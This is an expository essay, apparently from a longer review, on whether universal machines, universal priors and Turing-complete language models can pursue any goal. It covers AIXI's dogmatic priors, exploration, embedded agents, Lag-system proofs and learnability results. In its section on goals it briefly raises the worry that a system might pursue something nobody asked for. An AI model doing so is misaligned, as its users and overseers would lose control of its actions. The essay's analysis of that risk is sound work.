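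Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, Υ, distinguishes between policies, but it depends on the machine used to weight the environments. Suppose AIXI's first action is to turn left, and consider an environment that never gives any reward after that first action but always gives full reward after any other. A new universal prior can give this environment a weight of 0.99 and share the other 0.01 among the rest. Measured with the new prior, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts by turning right scores at least 0.99.

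One can also keep the measure fixed and change AIXI's prior. A suitable dogmatic prior brings AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the lowest any agent can get. If the measure's universal prior is changed instead, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can be given almost the highest possible score. An intelligence score therefore means little without a specified machine and a reason for choosing it.

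### What survives of Armstrong's argument

Armstrong wrote that AIXI is more successful than any other agent "up to a finite constant". This kind of claim is correct for prediction, because a forecaster with a universal prior loses only a bounded amount in total. But the circling robot earns 0.11 per cycle where it could earn 1. It falls 890 behind in a thousand cycles and 890,000 behind in a million, so no constant bounds the gap.

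This failure is worse than the one in Hutter's two worlds, where the first action decides everything and any agent might choose wrongly. The circling robot could switch to delivering boxes at any time, and a simpler robot that occasionally tried something new would soon overtake it. Hutter had expected AIXI to be universally optimal, and Leike concludes that the results seriously challenge this. AIXI still has the highest expected reward under its own prior, but this is true by definition and equally true of the circling robot.

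Armstrong's main conclusion, that some capable agent could exist for nearly every goal, still holds. Dogmatic priors even support it in an odd way, because if a computable policy is excellent at delivering boxes, some dogmatic universal prior makes AIXI follow it. But whoever built that prior had to know the policy already, so the prior's universality contributes nothing to the robot's skill.

The results count more against the stronger claim that AIXI can pursue any goal once someone changes its reward. A bad prior can make AIXI's behaviour almost independent of the goal specified in its formula. For example, if the operator starts rewarding deliveries to room 14 instead of room 12, the circling robot will keep circling as long as it still gets a little reward for doing so.

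### Looking for a natural machine

One could reply that nobody would choose such a machine by accident. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and hope these examples will help others define a natural one. Their theorems show only that universality does not guarantee success, so AIXI with a sensible prior may still do very well.

A natural machine is hard to define precisely. An obvious test requires a short interpreter in both directions between the new machine and some standard one. This limits how much bias the new machine can introduce, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem. The test may also fail to exclude the dogmatic machine. With a threshold of 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only about 4 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. In the other direction, the interpreter must describe the standard machine, the threshold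 and the enforced policy, which takes few bits if the policy is as simple as staying still. The physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine by looking for a stable set of weights over all universal machines, based on how easily each one simulates the others, but he found that no such weights exist.

Banning trap worlds doesn't solve the problem either, because some traps are real. A robot should avoid rolling towards a stairwell even if it has never tested what happens there. A good prior must distinguish real dangers from imaginary ones before the agent has tried either, which requires knowledge of the actual world. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that one remedy may be to train an approximate universal predictor on as much interesting data as possible. The agent's good judgement would then come largely from the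 data.

### Making the agent explore

Another reply is to make the agent try actions that it expects to be worse. Researchers usually measure success by asymptotic optimality, meaning that the value of the agent's policy approaches the best value still achievable from wherever the agent has ended up. AIXI doesn't have this property in all computable environments. To achieve it, an agent has to keep exploring forever, and each exploration has to last long enough to show whether the new behaviour works better.

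There are several ways to do this. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp switches to exploration whenever it expects to learn enough from it, and its average shortfall per cycle goes to zero. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random, weighted by the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. The circling robot would pick something other than the trap world about once in eleven draws, and would then probably try a delivery and discover its mistake. Leike proves that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling goes to zero. Leike and Hutter also mention optimism, in which the agent plans for the most favourable hypotheses that still fit its experience.

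More recently, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced an agent that predicts the total reward that would follow each available action, without modelling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it takes a random one. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, the agent's shortfall eventually stays below any chosen positive level. The randomness is important because Lattimore and Hutter proved earlier that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee that its shortfall will eventually stay below a given level if that level is under a quarter of the maximum value. The new proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include a correct description of the rewards its own behaviour will bring. This is a demanding condition, since that behaviour depends on the agent's predictions.

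Exploration can also destroy the agent. Suppose the robot passes a stairwell once a day, and one of its two actions there would send it down the stairs. If it acts at random 1% of the time, it has a 0.5% chance of falling each day, even if it knows the stairs are there. The chance that it falls within a thousand days is more than 99%. At the bottom, no action brings any reward, so all actions are equally good and the robot counts as asymptotically optimal.

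Leike argues that an agent in a world with traps either gets caught in one or is not asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality requires checking every trap for hidden rewards. The criterion also ignores any finite period, so an agent could waste its first million cycles and still satisfy it. Leike proves a more useful result for worlds where an agent can always recover from its mistakes. If future rewards are suitably discounted, Thompson sampling's average loss per cycle, compared with the best policy, goes to zero. That comes close to guaranteeing success at a chosen goal, but it depends on mistakes being recoverable, which no universality theorem can establish.

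### An agent inside its own world

Even with a good prior, AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it is uncomputable and considers only computable environments. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. AIXI's definition assumes that nothing in the environment can alter how it chooses its actions, but a falling pallet could crush a real warehouse robot's computer. If the environment contains another AIXI, the usual proof that the first AIXI's predictions converge to the truth no longer applies.

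The most direct repair is to use one universal prior to predict both the agent's actions and the observations that follow. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail even in a trivial environment that repeats each action back to the agent. For certain sequences of actions, the prior never becomes reliably confident of the next observation. These sequences are uncomputable and chosen to make the prior fail, so an agent of this kind might never produce one. Rescaling the prior so that its predictions always add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment.

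Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, attempted a fuller repair in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that describes both the agent's own behaviour and everything around it. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations. If it faces an exact copy of itself, for example, it can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

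For this to work, one of the agent's hypotheses must describe the true universe, including the agent and its hypotheses, which threatens an endless regress. A reflective oracle can avoid this regress. It is a device that answers questions about the probable output of programs that can consult the same oracle, and it avoids paradoxes by answering some borderline questions at random. Meulemans and colleagues use such oracles and also construct an alternative. They prove that the agent's predictions then converge to the truth about what it experiences, even when its universe contains other agents of the same kind.

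The repair therefore restores the guarantee for prediction, but the agent can still be dogmatic. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make that policy the agent's best choice and that its experience will never contradict. Embeddedness may make the problem worse. An ordinary agent may believe that leaving the charging station causes disaster. An embedded agent can also believe that deciding to leave is evidence that it has been living in a bad universe all along, so it never leaves and never tests the belief. Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem how to make such agents explore enough to escape these beliefs without endangering themselves.

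## Does running any program amount to pursuing any goal?

Unlike AIXI, large language models can be built, and since 2023 researchers at Google and the University of Alberta have proved that some of them are universal in Turing's sense. These models can run any program, given the right input and enough memory, and some programs pursue goals. But universality doesn't show that a model can pursue any goal, because members of the same group have also shown that untrained networks, which pursue no goals, are universal.

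### Adding a memory

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its context window limits how much text it can take in at once. If it also chooses each token by a fixed rule, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and no other memory. Such a machine can't be universal, because some computations need more memory than it has.

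In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) removed this limit by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that can grow without limit. A control program fetches a prompt from the memory, passes it to the model, stores any values that the reply assigns, and then fetches the next prompt. Schuurmans kept this program very simple so that it could not perform universal computation by itself.

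The prompts make the model imitate one of the smallest known universal Turing machines, which has 15 states and 2 tape symbols. That gives 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. The model gave the right reply in all 29. This is enough for a proof, because every step of every computation is one of these cases.

Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, and this one could not reliably follow "if, then, else" instructions, so the prompts use only "if, then". A system can therefore be universal and still get a simple conditional wrong.

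### Lag systems

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) acknowledges that the control program was a weakness of this result. It replaces the program with a simpler loop based on a Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step, it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol.

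For example, take the string A B C′ D, where the dash marks a position, and three rules that look at the first two symbols:

- If neither has the mark, add a copy of the first symbol.
- If the second has the mark, add a marked copy of the first.
- If the first has the mark, add an unmarked copy of it.

| Steps taken | String | First two symbols | Symbol to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A B C′ D | A B | A |
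| 1 | B C′ D A | B C′ | B′ |
| 2 | C′ D A B′ | C′ D | C |
| 3 | D A B′ C | | |

The string rotates as symbols leave the front and rejoin at the back, and the mark has moved from C to B. The mark acts as the reading head of a Turing machine, so the head can move left. Moving right is harder, and Schuurmans and colleagues do it by sending extra marks around the string at different speeds. When the head reaches the end of the tape, a rule adds two symbols instead of one, so the string grows. Without such rules, the string would keep its original length and the system could not be universal.

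Translating the 15-state machine in this way gives 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and 16 of those rules add two symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues put all the rules in a single prompt, followed by the first two symbols of the string, and gave it to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their loop adds the model's reply to the end of the string and moves along by one symbol. With randomness turned off, Gemini gave the right reply for all 2,027 rules.

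This finite test covers infinitely many computations. The universal Turing machine can run any program, and the Lag system reproduces everything that machine does. The researchers tested every prompt Gemini can receive during these computations, and Gemini answered each one correctly. If the string is correct at some step, Gemini therefore receives the correct two symbols and responds correctly, so the string is also correct at the next step, however long the computation runs.

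The construction used in the proof is slow. In a string of n symbols, moving the head one square to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps, each a call to the model. With 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls. If the model made one random error per million calls, it would complete this move correctly only about 38% of the time.

Universality doesn't require a sophisticated model either. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that the same loop can run any program even when its model is a 4-gram model, a table that gives the next token for each sequence of three tokens.

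### Universality before training

Schuurmans and colleagues ended by conjecturing that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already, a claim they called "admittedly extreme". Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested this in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, using a smaller universal Lag system with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols.

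The experiment used networks with random weights that were kept frozen. An untrained network can't follow written instructions, so two additional networks were trained to convert its inputs and outputs. An encoder gives each symbol a code, which is a list of numbers, and a decoder turns codes back into symbols. Training adjusted the codes until the frozen network, given the codes for two symbols, produced the code for whatever the matching rule required.

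Lewandowski and colleagues tried three designs, including an attention network of the kind used in current language models, and repeated the experiment from 30 random starting points. With codes 64 numbers long, every run succeeded on all 1,857 rules, and some runs needed only about 1,000 rounds of training. By the same reasoning as for Gemini, each of these systems can run any program. Meta's Llama 4, which was already trained, also passed the test with a written prompt instead of learned codes.

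A frozen random network controlling the warehouse robot would send meaningless commands. The robot might always end up spinning on the spot, but, like the marble in the bowl, it couldn't get round an obstacle. A system can therefore be universal without pursuing anything. Pursuing a goal doesn't require universality either, since a robot could deliver boxes from every corridor by following a finite lookup table, which isn't universal.

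Training may turn a network into something that pursues goals. But the network could already be made to run any program before training, so universality can't explain the change.

### Does the encoder do the work?

One might object that these networks are not really untrained, because their encoder is trained. Its codes contain about 250 × 64 = 16,000 adjustable numbers, which training chose to satisfy the 1,857 rules. An ordinary language model also has a trained table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, so it would be fair to say that Lewandowski and colleagues trained one part of a model and froze the rest.

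The encoder can't apply the rules alone, because it handles one symbol at a time and the rules depend on pairs. The frozen network has to combine the two codes, which it does by mixing them in a fixed and complicated way. Three quite different designs all did this well enough, which suggests that universality is easy to achieve.

The conclusion about goals holds even if the objection is right. Lewandowski and colleagues trained the encoder to match a list of rules about symbols, not to deliver boxes, so the encoder and the network together are universal but pursue no goal. The same is true of the 15-state Turing machine, which has no neural network. Its entire table would fit on an index card, and it delivers boxes only if someone writes a suitable program on its tape.

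### What training adds

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a language model's programmability but isn't the source of its computing power. Programmability is how easily a user can find the input that produces a given computation. Llama 4 accepts instructions in English, whereas the random networks need specially learned codes. The researchers infer that when a language model fails at a task, one can in principle blame the prompt, because universality guarantees that a suitable prompt exists for any computable behaviour.

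A model that can run any program can pursue any goal only in a weak sense. The prompt it needs may be a complete program for the task, written in coded symbols that a loop feeds to the model two at a time. Whoever writes that program must already know how to do the task. A user who asks a trained model in English how to get a box past a pallet can benefit from what the model has learned about boxes and pallets. With an untrained network, the user would have to put all of that knowledge into the program.

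The length of the interpreter in the invariance theorem roughly measures the difference. For an untrained network to imitate a trained model, the interpreter could consist of the trained model's weights and the code that runs them. If the model has a billion weights of 16 bits each, that is at least 16 billion bits. The theorem treats this length as a constant, but in practice the user would have to supply an entire trained model instead of typing a sentence. Programmability in this sense includes most of what makes a trained model useful and most of what would enable it to pursue a goal.

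The word also leaves out the effect of training, which influences how a model acts when the prompt doesn't specify, and whether it follows the prompt at all. A model that refuses a request, or does something nobody asked for, shows a tendency that the user didn't program.

### One transformer or a transformer in a loop

A more recent proof seems to contradict these results. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single fixed transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, is not Turing-complete. The transformer in the proof has limited numerical precision and reads its whole input and all its own working, however long they become.

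Each extra term in the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1 changes the answer. A transformer uses numbers to track how far apart tokens are, and with limited precision these numbers eventually repeat. It also gives each token a weight, and rounding can turn very small weights into zero. Qiao and colleagues prove that once the sum is long enough, adding a certain number of terms does not change the transformer's output, so it gives the same answer to two sums with different correct answers.

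Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. If someone changes one token in an input of n tokens, other than the last, the transformer's output scores change by at most

C · (ln n)^(L − 1) / n,

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the transformer. With two layers, going from a thousand tokens to a million makes this limit 500 times smaller. The transformer therefore can't give correct answers at every length while keeping its preferred token ahead of the others by a fixed margin. Whether it could be Turing-complete without that requirement, or other assumptions, is an open question.

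Qiao and colleagues show that for every Turing machine, there is an agent that gives the same output whenever the machine halts. They define an agent as two transformers with a memory and a few simple tools. One transformer determines whether to continue, and the other computes the next step. The tools fetch the relevant part of the memory and write the result back.

The proofs are compatible because they concern different arrangements. At each step of the Lag-system loop, Gemini reads the same instructions and only two symbols from a long string. The string is stored outside the model, so its length doesn't affect how precise the model must be. The loop is therefore more like Qiao and colleagues' agent than their single transformer. Lewandowski and colleagues call universality intrinsic to decoding, the process by which a language model produces text token by token. But their version of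 decoding is unusual because it reads from the front of a string, writes at the back and sometimes adds two symbols in one step.

Cui, Wei and He argue in *Position* (2026) that a fixed model's computing power depends heavily on context management, the method that decides which text the model receives at each step. Coding assistants, for example, can replace earlier text with a summary, but a system that relied on summaries alone could not even check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical. If the method lets the system run Python programs, the system is universal regardless of the model, because Python is universal.

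| What a fixed model works with | Computing power | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A limited window and no other memory | Finite automaton | Schuurmans |
| A limited window, with summaries of earlier text | At most a fixed amount of memory | Cui and colleagues |
| The front of a string, adding one symbol per step | Memory proportional to the input | Schuurmans and colleagues |
| The front of a string, adding one or two symbols per step | Turing-complete | Schuurmans and colleagues |
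| The whole input and its own working, at limited precision | Not Turing-complete | Qiao and colleagues |
| An external memory and simple tools | Turing-complete | Qiao and colleagues |

The order of the quantifiers also matters. Cui and colleagues find that many earlier papers prove only that for every input length, there is a transformer that can handle inputs of that length. These proofs allow a different transformer for each length, like the forty robots built for forty different rooms, and don't show that one transformer can handle all lengths.

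Qiao and colleagues' theorem also shows that for each Turing machine there is a matching agent, whose weights contain that machine's table. But one of these machines is universal, so its matching agent can run every program. This is possible because, as Turing showed, one program can serve as data for another. None of these papers offers a similar step from an agent for each goal to a single agent for all goals.

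For actual agents, reliability matters more than handling inputs of unlimited length. Qiao and colleagues tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. Each model either answered in one go or worked as an agent that chose one operation at a time, calculated it and wrote the result back to memory. With GLM-4.5-Air, working as an agent raised accuracy from 73% to 83% overall and by 35 percentage points on the longest expressions. On short expressions the agents sometimes did no better, or did worse, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Thirty operations are too few to test a theorem about unlimited length, but the results show that a memory and a loop can make the same model much more reliable.

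### Running a goal-seeking program and having a goal

The inference from universality to goals can now be set out in four steps:

1. For every computable policy, some program makes a universal machine follow it.
2. For every goal in some large class, some computable policy pursues it.
3. Therefore, for every goal in that class, some program makes the universal machine pursue it.
4. Therefore, the universal machine can pursue any goal in that class.

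Step 3 follows from the first two if the machine has suitable sensors and motors and is fast enough. Step 4 is ambiguous. It may repeat step 3, in which case it is true but applies equally to any laptop with enough memory. Or it may mean that the machine, when told a goal, can work out what to do and do it. That doesn't follow, because in step 3 the machine pursues the goal by running a program that someone has written for it, and step 4 leaves out the program.

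The goal belongs to the program, because it changes with the program and stays the same when only the machine changes. Suppose Gemini, in its loop, runs a program that steers the robot to room 12. If someone substitutes a program for room 14, the robot goes to room 14. If someone keeps the original program but replaces Gemini with a laptop, or with one of the untrained networks and its codes, the robot still goes to room 12, leaving aside differences in speed.

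Gemini receives only a list of rules and two coded symbols, with no mention of boxes or rooms. Gemini is in the same position as the clerk who works through an AGI's program by hand. Even if Google has trained Gemini to refuse certain requests, that training doesn't affect where the robot goes as long as Gemini keeps applying the rules.

A goal is no less real for belonging to a program. Deutsch thinks a person is a program running on a universal brain, so on his view human goals belong to programs too. But it would be a mistake to infer those goals from the brain's universality.

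Language models used as agents are a less clear-cut case. The instruction "take the box to room 12" is not a program in Turing's sense, because it leaves out nearly every step, and the model has to supply those steps from what it has learned. The same instruction would not have the intended effect on an untrained network. The goal comes from the prompt, but the ability to pursue it comes largely from the trained weights, which may also produce tendencies that persist across prompts. Whether such a model "has" the goal depends partly on what "has" means. We need experiments to find out how steadily the model pursues the goal, because proofs about coded symbols don't establish that.

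### Does it matter whose goal it is?

Someone could accept all this and still reply that it makes no practical difference. If the right prompt can turn a system into any agent, the system is useful or dangerous whether or not it has goals of its own. A robot that runs someone over does the same harm whether the goal belongs to the model, a program or the user.

That is correct about the damage, but the danger can't come from universality. Ordinary computers have been able to run any program, within the limits of their memory, for decades. Anyone who already has a complete program for a harmful agent can run it on a laptop, and has no reason to make 980,400 calls to Gemini to move a reading head by one square. A promptable system creates a new danger or benefit only if it offers something that a laptop doesn't.

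Beyond universality, the most important requirement would be that a short prompt is enough to produce an agent, even for people who could not write one themselves. This is programmability in the demanding sense, and it has to come from training. The system must also carry out long tasks without letting errors build up, and it needs some way to act on the world, such as motors or access to other people's computers. It also has to do what the prompt asks. A model that refuses harmful requests cannot serve as "any agent", even though it is still universal. All of these are matters of degree, and two universal systems can differ in them.

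The reply also covers only goals that users supply. Another worry is that a system will pursue something nobody asked for, and in that case its own tendencies do matter. Making the system easier to program doesn't remove this worry, because the shorter the prompt needed to produce a capable agent, the more of the agent's decisions depend on its training rather than on the user.

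## Can training find whatever a network can represent?

The best argument from universal approximation to goals starts from the fact that a policy is a function from histories to actions. For any continuous function, some network approximates it as closely as one likes. So if some policy gets boxes to room 12 from every corridor, some network does too, and the same is true of every other goal a policy can pursue. Abrupt switches between actions are not an obstacle for a robot with finitely many possible histories, because a continuous function can take any values at finitely many points.

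This conclusion is correct, but it only means that a suitable network exists. Developers have to find one by starting with some weights and adjusting them to fit data, which can go wrong in three ways. The network may be too small to represent a good policy (approximation error), bad policies may fit the data as well as good ones (estimation error), or the training method may never reach weights that fit the data (optimisation error). Universal approximation removes only approximation error.

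### Too many functions fit the data

Suppose the robot has ten sensors, each either on or off, and must use them to decide whether to stop. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible readings. A yes-or-no function gives one of two answers for each reading, so there are 2^1,024 such functions. If an engineer labels 500 of the readings, the other 524 can each take either answer, so 2^524 functions, a number with 158 digits, match all the labels. For any reading the engineer didn't label, exactly half of these matching functions output stop and half output go.

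A network that can represent all 2^1,024 functions can represent every function that fits the training data, good or bad, and making it more expressive would not rule any out. Training therefore has to favour some functions over others, a preference called inductive bias. For example, a bias towards functions whose output seldom changes when one sensor flips might work well here. Inductive bias comes from the network's design and the training method, not from universality.

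The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "stop if the pallet is closer than t metres" can label any single distance either way. But no value of t produces "stop" at the farther of two distances and "go" at the nearer one, so the dimension of this class is 1. The class of all functions on the ten sensors has dimension 1,024.

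A class of functions is learnable in the standard sense if, for any error rate and level of confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whichever function in the class is the target and however the inputs are distributed. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) explains that this is possible if and only if the class's VC dimension is finite. The class of all computable functions is not learnable in this sense. For any finite set of inputs and any labels for them, a program can store the list and return those labels, so the VC dimension is infinite.

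No fixed amount of data is enough to learn every computable function. Suppose a learner gets m examples drawn from 2m equally likely inputs, each labelled by a coin toss. It sees at most half of the inputs and can only guess the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of all inputs wrong. At least one of the possible labellings must therefore be that hard for it, and all of them are computable.

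This is consistent with Solomonoff's bound, which grows with the length of the source's program. A list of m coin tosses usually needs a program of about m bits, so no single bound covers every source.

Any real network has finitely many settings, so its VC dimension is finite. A billion weights of 16 bits each allow at most 2^(16 billion) functions, so the dimension is at most 16 billion. Enough data would therefore identify the function in principle, but training still has to find weights that fit. Zhao points out that some computable functions, such as cryptographic ones, are unlearnable for this kind of reason. Suppose the door to room 12 opens only to a daily code, which a good cipher computes from the date and a secret key. A network whose weights include the key could open the door every day. Training on thousands of old codes will not produce that network, even though the network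 is small and easy to describe.

### What gradient descent can learn

Some theorems are about learning itself. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved one about stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights a little after each example. It can learn, almost as accurately, anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from a reasonable number of examples. "Efficient" and "reasonable" mean that the time and the number of examples grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The result still holds when the weight updates contain small random errors.

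This result is much closer to what the argument about goals requires, but it relies on a specially built starting network. Abbe and Sandon choose the initial weights so that training makes the network imitate another learning algorithm step by step. The same starting network can serve for every problem within a chosen limit on time and data, whatever the function to be learned. But someone has to design that network, just as someone has to write the program a universal machine runs. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to train networks this way. Their theorem shows that any proof that deep learning can't learn some efficiently learnable task must add further assumptions, such as a random starting network.

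Their second result shows how much the training method matters. A parity function picks out some of the input bits and reports whether an odd number of them are 1. With n bits there are 2^n parity functions, and ordinary algebra identifies the right one from little more than n examples. Full gradient descent, which averages over all possible examples before each update, fails at this if the updates contain even a minute amount of noise. For large enough n, it cannot exceed an accuracy of

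1/2 + 2^(−n/10)

in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, given similarly generous limits on the size of the updates. If 1,000 bits are enough for the theorem to apply, a million trillion trillion steps would leave the network practically no better than a coin.

This happens because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. Once the method averages over every input, the update hardly depends on which parity function is the target, and the noise hides the remaining difference. Single examples still contain information about the target, so the specially built network can learn parities one example at a time. The same network architecture can therefore represent a function, learn it by one method and fail to learn it by another.

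### Learning from worked steps

Another theorem comes closer to the claim that training can produce any agent. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proved that very simple language models can learn any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently. The models are linear, meaning that they score each possible next token with a weighted sum over the text so far. Malach's informal version of the theorem covers "any computer program or intelligent agent that can be simulated by a computer", given the right training data.

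The training data must show the steps of the computation as well as its result. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can efficiently learn all efficiently computable functions from inputs and answers alone. Written-out steps break the task into pieces that are each simple enough for a linear rule, and the trained model generates these steps before giving its answer. For parity, the number of extra tokens needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of bits.

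*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) illustrates the reason with training text in which each token records one step of a Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The table of the 15-state universal machine, for example, has only 30 entries. A learner that has seen each entry in use can copy the whole table, whereas one that saw only the final outputs would have to guess the intermediate steps.

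Malach tested the idea on multiplying two four-digit numbers. A simple network with 775 million weights, trained on examples that showed each step of the multiplication, got 96.9% of new problems exactly right. OpenAI's GPT-4, a far larger model without this training, got 5.3%.

Malach proves the theorem by generating the training text with a program that already computes the target function. For the warehouse robot, the text would be a complete log of the calculations of a program that delivers boxes, so anyone who can produce the log already has such a program. The theorem also uses a different set of data for each function, so it doesn't produce one model that pursues every goal.

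Developers can get some worked steps without the program, because people write down proofs, computer code and instructions. But most goals come with much less guidance. If the robot learns only whether each attempt delivered the box, it gets one bit per attempt, which doesn't show where it took a wrong turn. Zhao argues that this difference in feedback explains why models have learned to write code more reliably than they have learned from rewards alone. In Zhao's account, the recent successes of reward training in code and mathematics build on models that had already learned from text, and they combine rewards with structured checks.

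### Experiments on trained networks

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) at Google DeepMind ran an early large test in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and tested them on inputs unlike those in training. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they require, from a fixed number of states at the lowest level to a stack and then a tape. Transformers and simple recurrent networks failed to generalise on tasks above the lowest level. Only networks with an added stack or tape generalised on tasks that need one. Some models never generalised, however much data and training time they had, although they were large enough to fit their training data perfectly.

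More recent theories describe transformers in finer detail. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven such theories with trained models on 19 tasks. Six are about what a transformer can represent, and only one is about what it can learn.

One experiment used small four-layer transformers trained on inputs of 8 to 256 items, with up to 65,536 examples and five random starting points. Another used inputs of up to 32 items for training and up to 256 for testing, and tried 27 designs that differed in size and in how they encoded each item's position. A model passed if its accuracy, rescaled so that chance counts as zero, reached 90%.

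| Task | Trained and tested at the same length | Trained up to 32 items, tested up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Are most bits 1? | Learned | Learned |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | Not learned | Not learned |
| One look-up by content | Learned | Learned by some designs |
| Two look-ups in a chain | Only with 8 items | Not learned |
| Matching brackets, nested up to 4 deep | Learned | Not learned |
| Matching brackets, nested to any depth | Only up to 64 items | Learned in 1 of 135 runs |

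Parity gives the clearest evidence of a failure to learn. A table of 256 entries would solve the task for 8-bit strings, yet the transformers trained on 65,536 examples got only 50–59% of those same examples right. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is optimisation. Several theories had correctly predicted that parity would be hard, but wrongly attributed the difficulty to limits on what transformers can represent.

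The last row of the table shows the opposite extreme. A simple program that counts brackets translates directly into a transformer that works at every length, but only one of 135 training runs found a solution that worked on inputs of up to 256 items. A developer who tried one design a few times would probably not have found it.

Representability was still a useful guide in some cases. Under one theory, called C-RASP, a task counts as easy only if a short counting program solves it, and every such program translates into a transformer. Seven tasks were easy by this standard, and the small transformers learned six of them at full length. In another theory, transformers are compared with a broad class of circuits. Seventeen tasks were easy by that standard, and the transformers learned eight. The second theory gives only an upper limit on what transformers can represent, so an "easy" task there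 is just one that the theory doesn't rule out. A short, explicit construction is thus decent evidence that training will succeed. Membership in a very large class is poor evidence, and the class that universality theorems put a task in is the largest.

The experiments also support Malach's point about worked steps. The small transformers at first failed to learn whether a given link exists in a network of points, but succeeded when training gave feedback on every link rather than only on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues also tested large language models, which passed robustly on only two kinds of task without written reasoning. With reasoning turned on, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks with inputs of up to 128 items. Part of this gain comes from what the network can represent. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, transformers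 that write intermediate tokens can compute more than those that don't.

### Training on random programs

If the problem is that ordinary data cover too few tasks, one could train a network on everything computable. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They ran random programs on a universal machine, as in the definition of Solomonoff's prior, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. They limited the programs' length, running time and output length to keep the process finite.

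Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a network that predicted these data perfectly would match a limited version of the universal prior, and that raising the limits would bring this version closer to the full prior. Their proof assumes that the network can represent the prior and that training finds the right weights, assumptions they themselves call "unrealistic". It therefore doesn't show that training can find whatever a network can represent.

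Their experiments tested that step on a small scale. On sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, the largest transformers and recurrent networks predicted as well as the best possible method. Larger models also did better on the random programs, and large transformers trained on those programs did well on other tasks. This shows that training can find quite general prediction strategies and that varied data helps, but not that the networks approach the ideal for long programs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that Sterkenburg found that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal predictor's optimality properties.

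Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated what is lost when training comes close to the ideal without reaching it. Let η be the network's excess loss in bits, averaged over all the environments in the training mix. The extra prediction error is then also small on average, at most a constant times η. But in a single environment with weight w in the mix, it can be as large as about

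η / w.

For a universal prior, w is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the environment's shortest program. The possible error therefore doubles with each extra bit of program length.

The proof uses a predictor that is perfect except after one rare opening sequence. Suppose this opening has a probability of 2^(−30), about one in a billion, and the predictor guesses at random for the ten million symbols that follow it. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, but the opening is so rare that the expected total loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. The flaw would hardly affect training. But in a world that always begins with that opening, the predictor guesses at random ten million times in a row, while the ideal predictor would soon learn the pattern.

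The theorem shows that a low average loss allows such an extreme predictor, though real training may rarely produce one. The possibility still matters for goals because a predictor with an excellent average can fail in one particular warehouse, just as an agent with a high score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure can. Li and Teng also show that if no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the average error in use grows at most in proportion to log C + Cη. Adding training data from the warehouse reduces the danger by lowering C, but developers have to know in advance which environments matter.

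### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

Some cognitive scientists and computer scientists go further and argue that learning cannot produce human-like intelligence at all. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that the task is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow too fast for anyone to supply. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that responds appropriately to new situations more often than chance, if only by a modest margin. Her method is allowed to fail most of the time.

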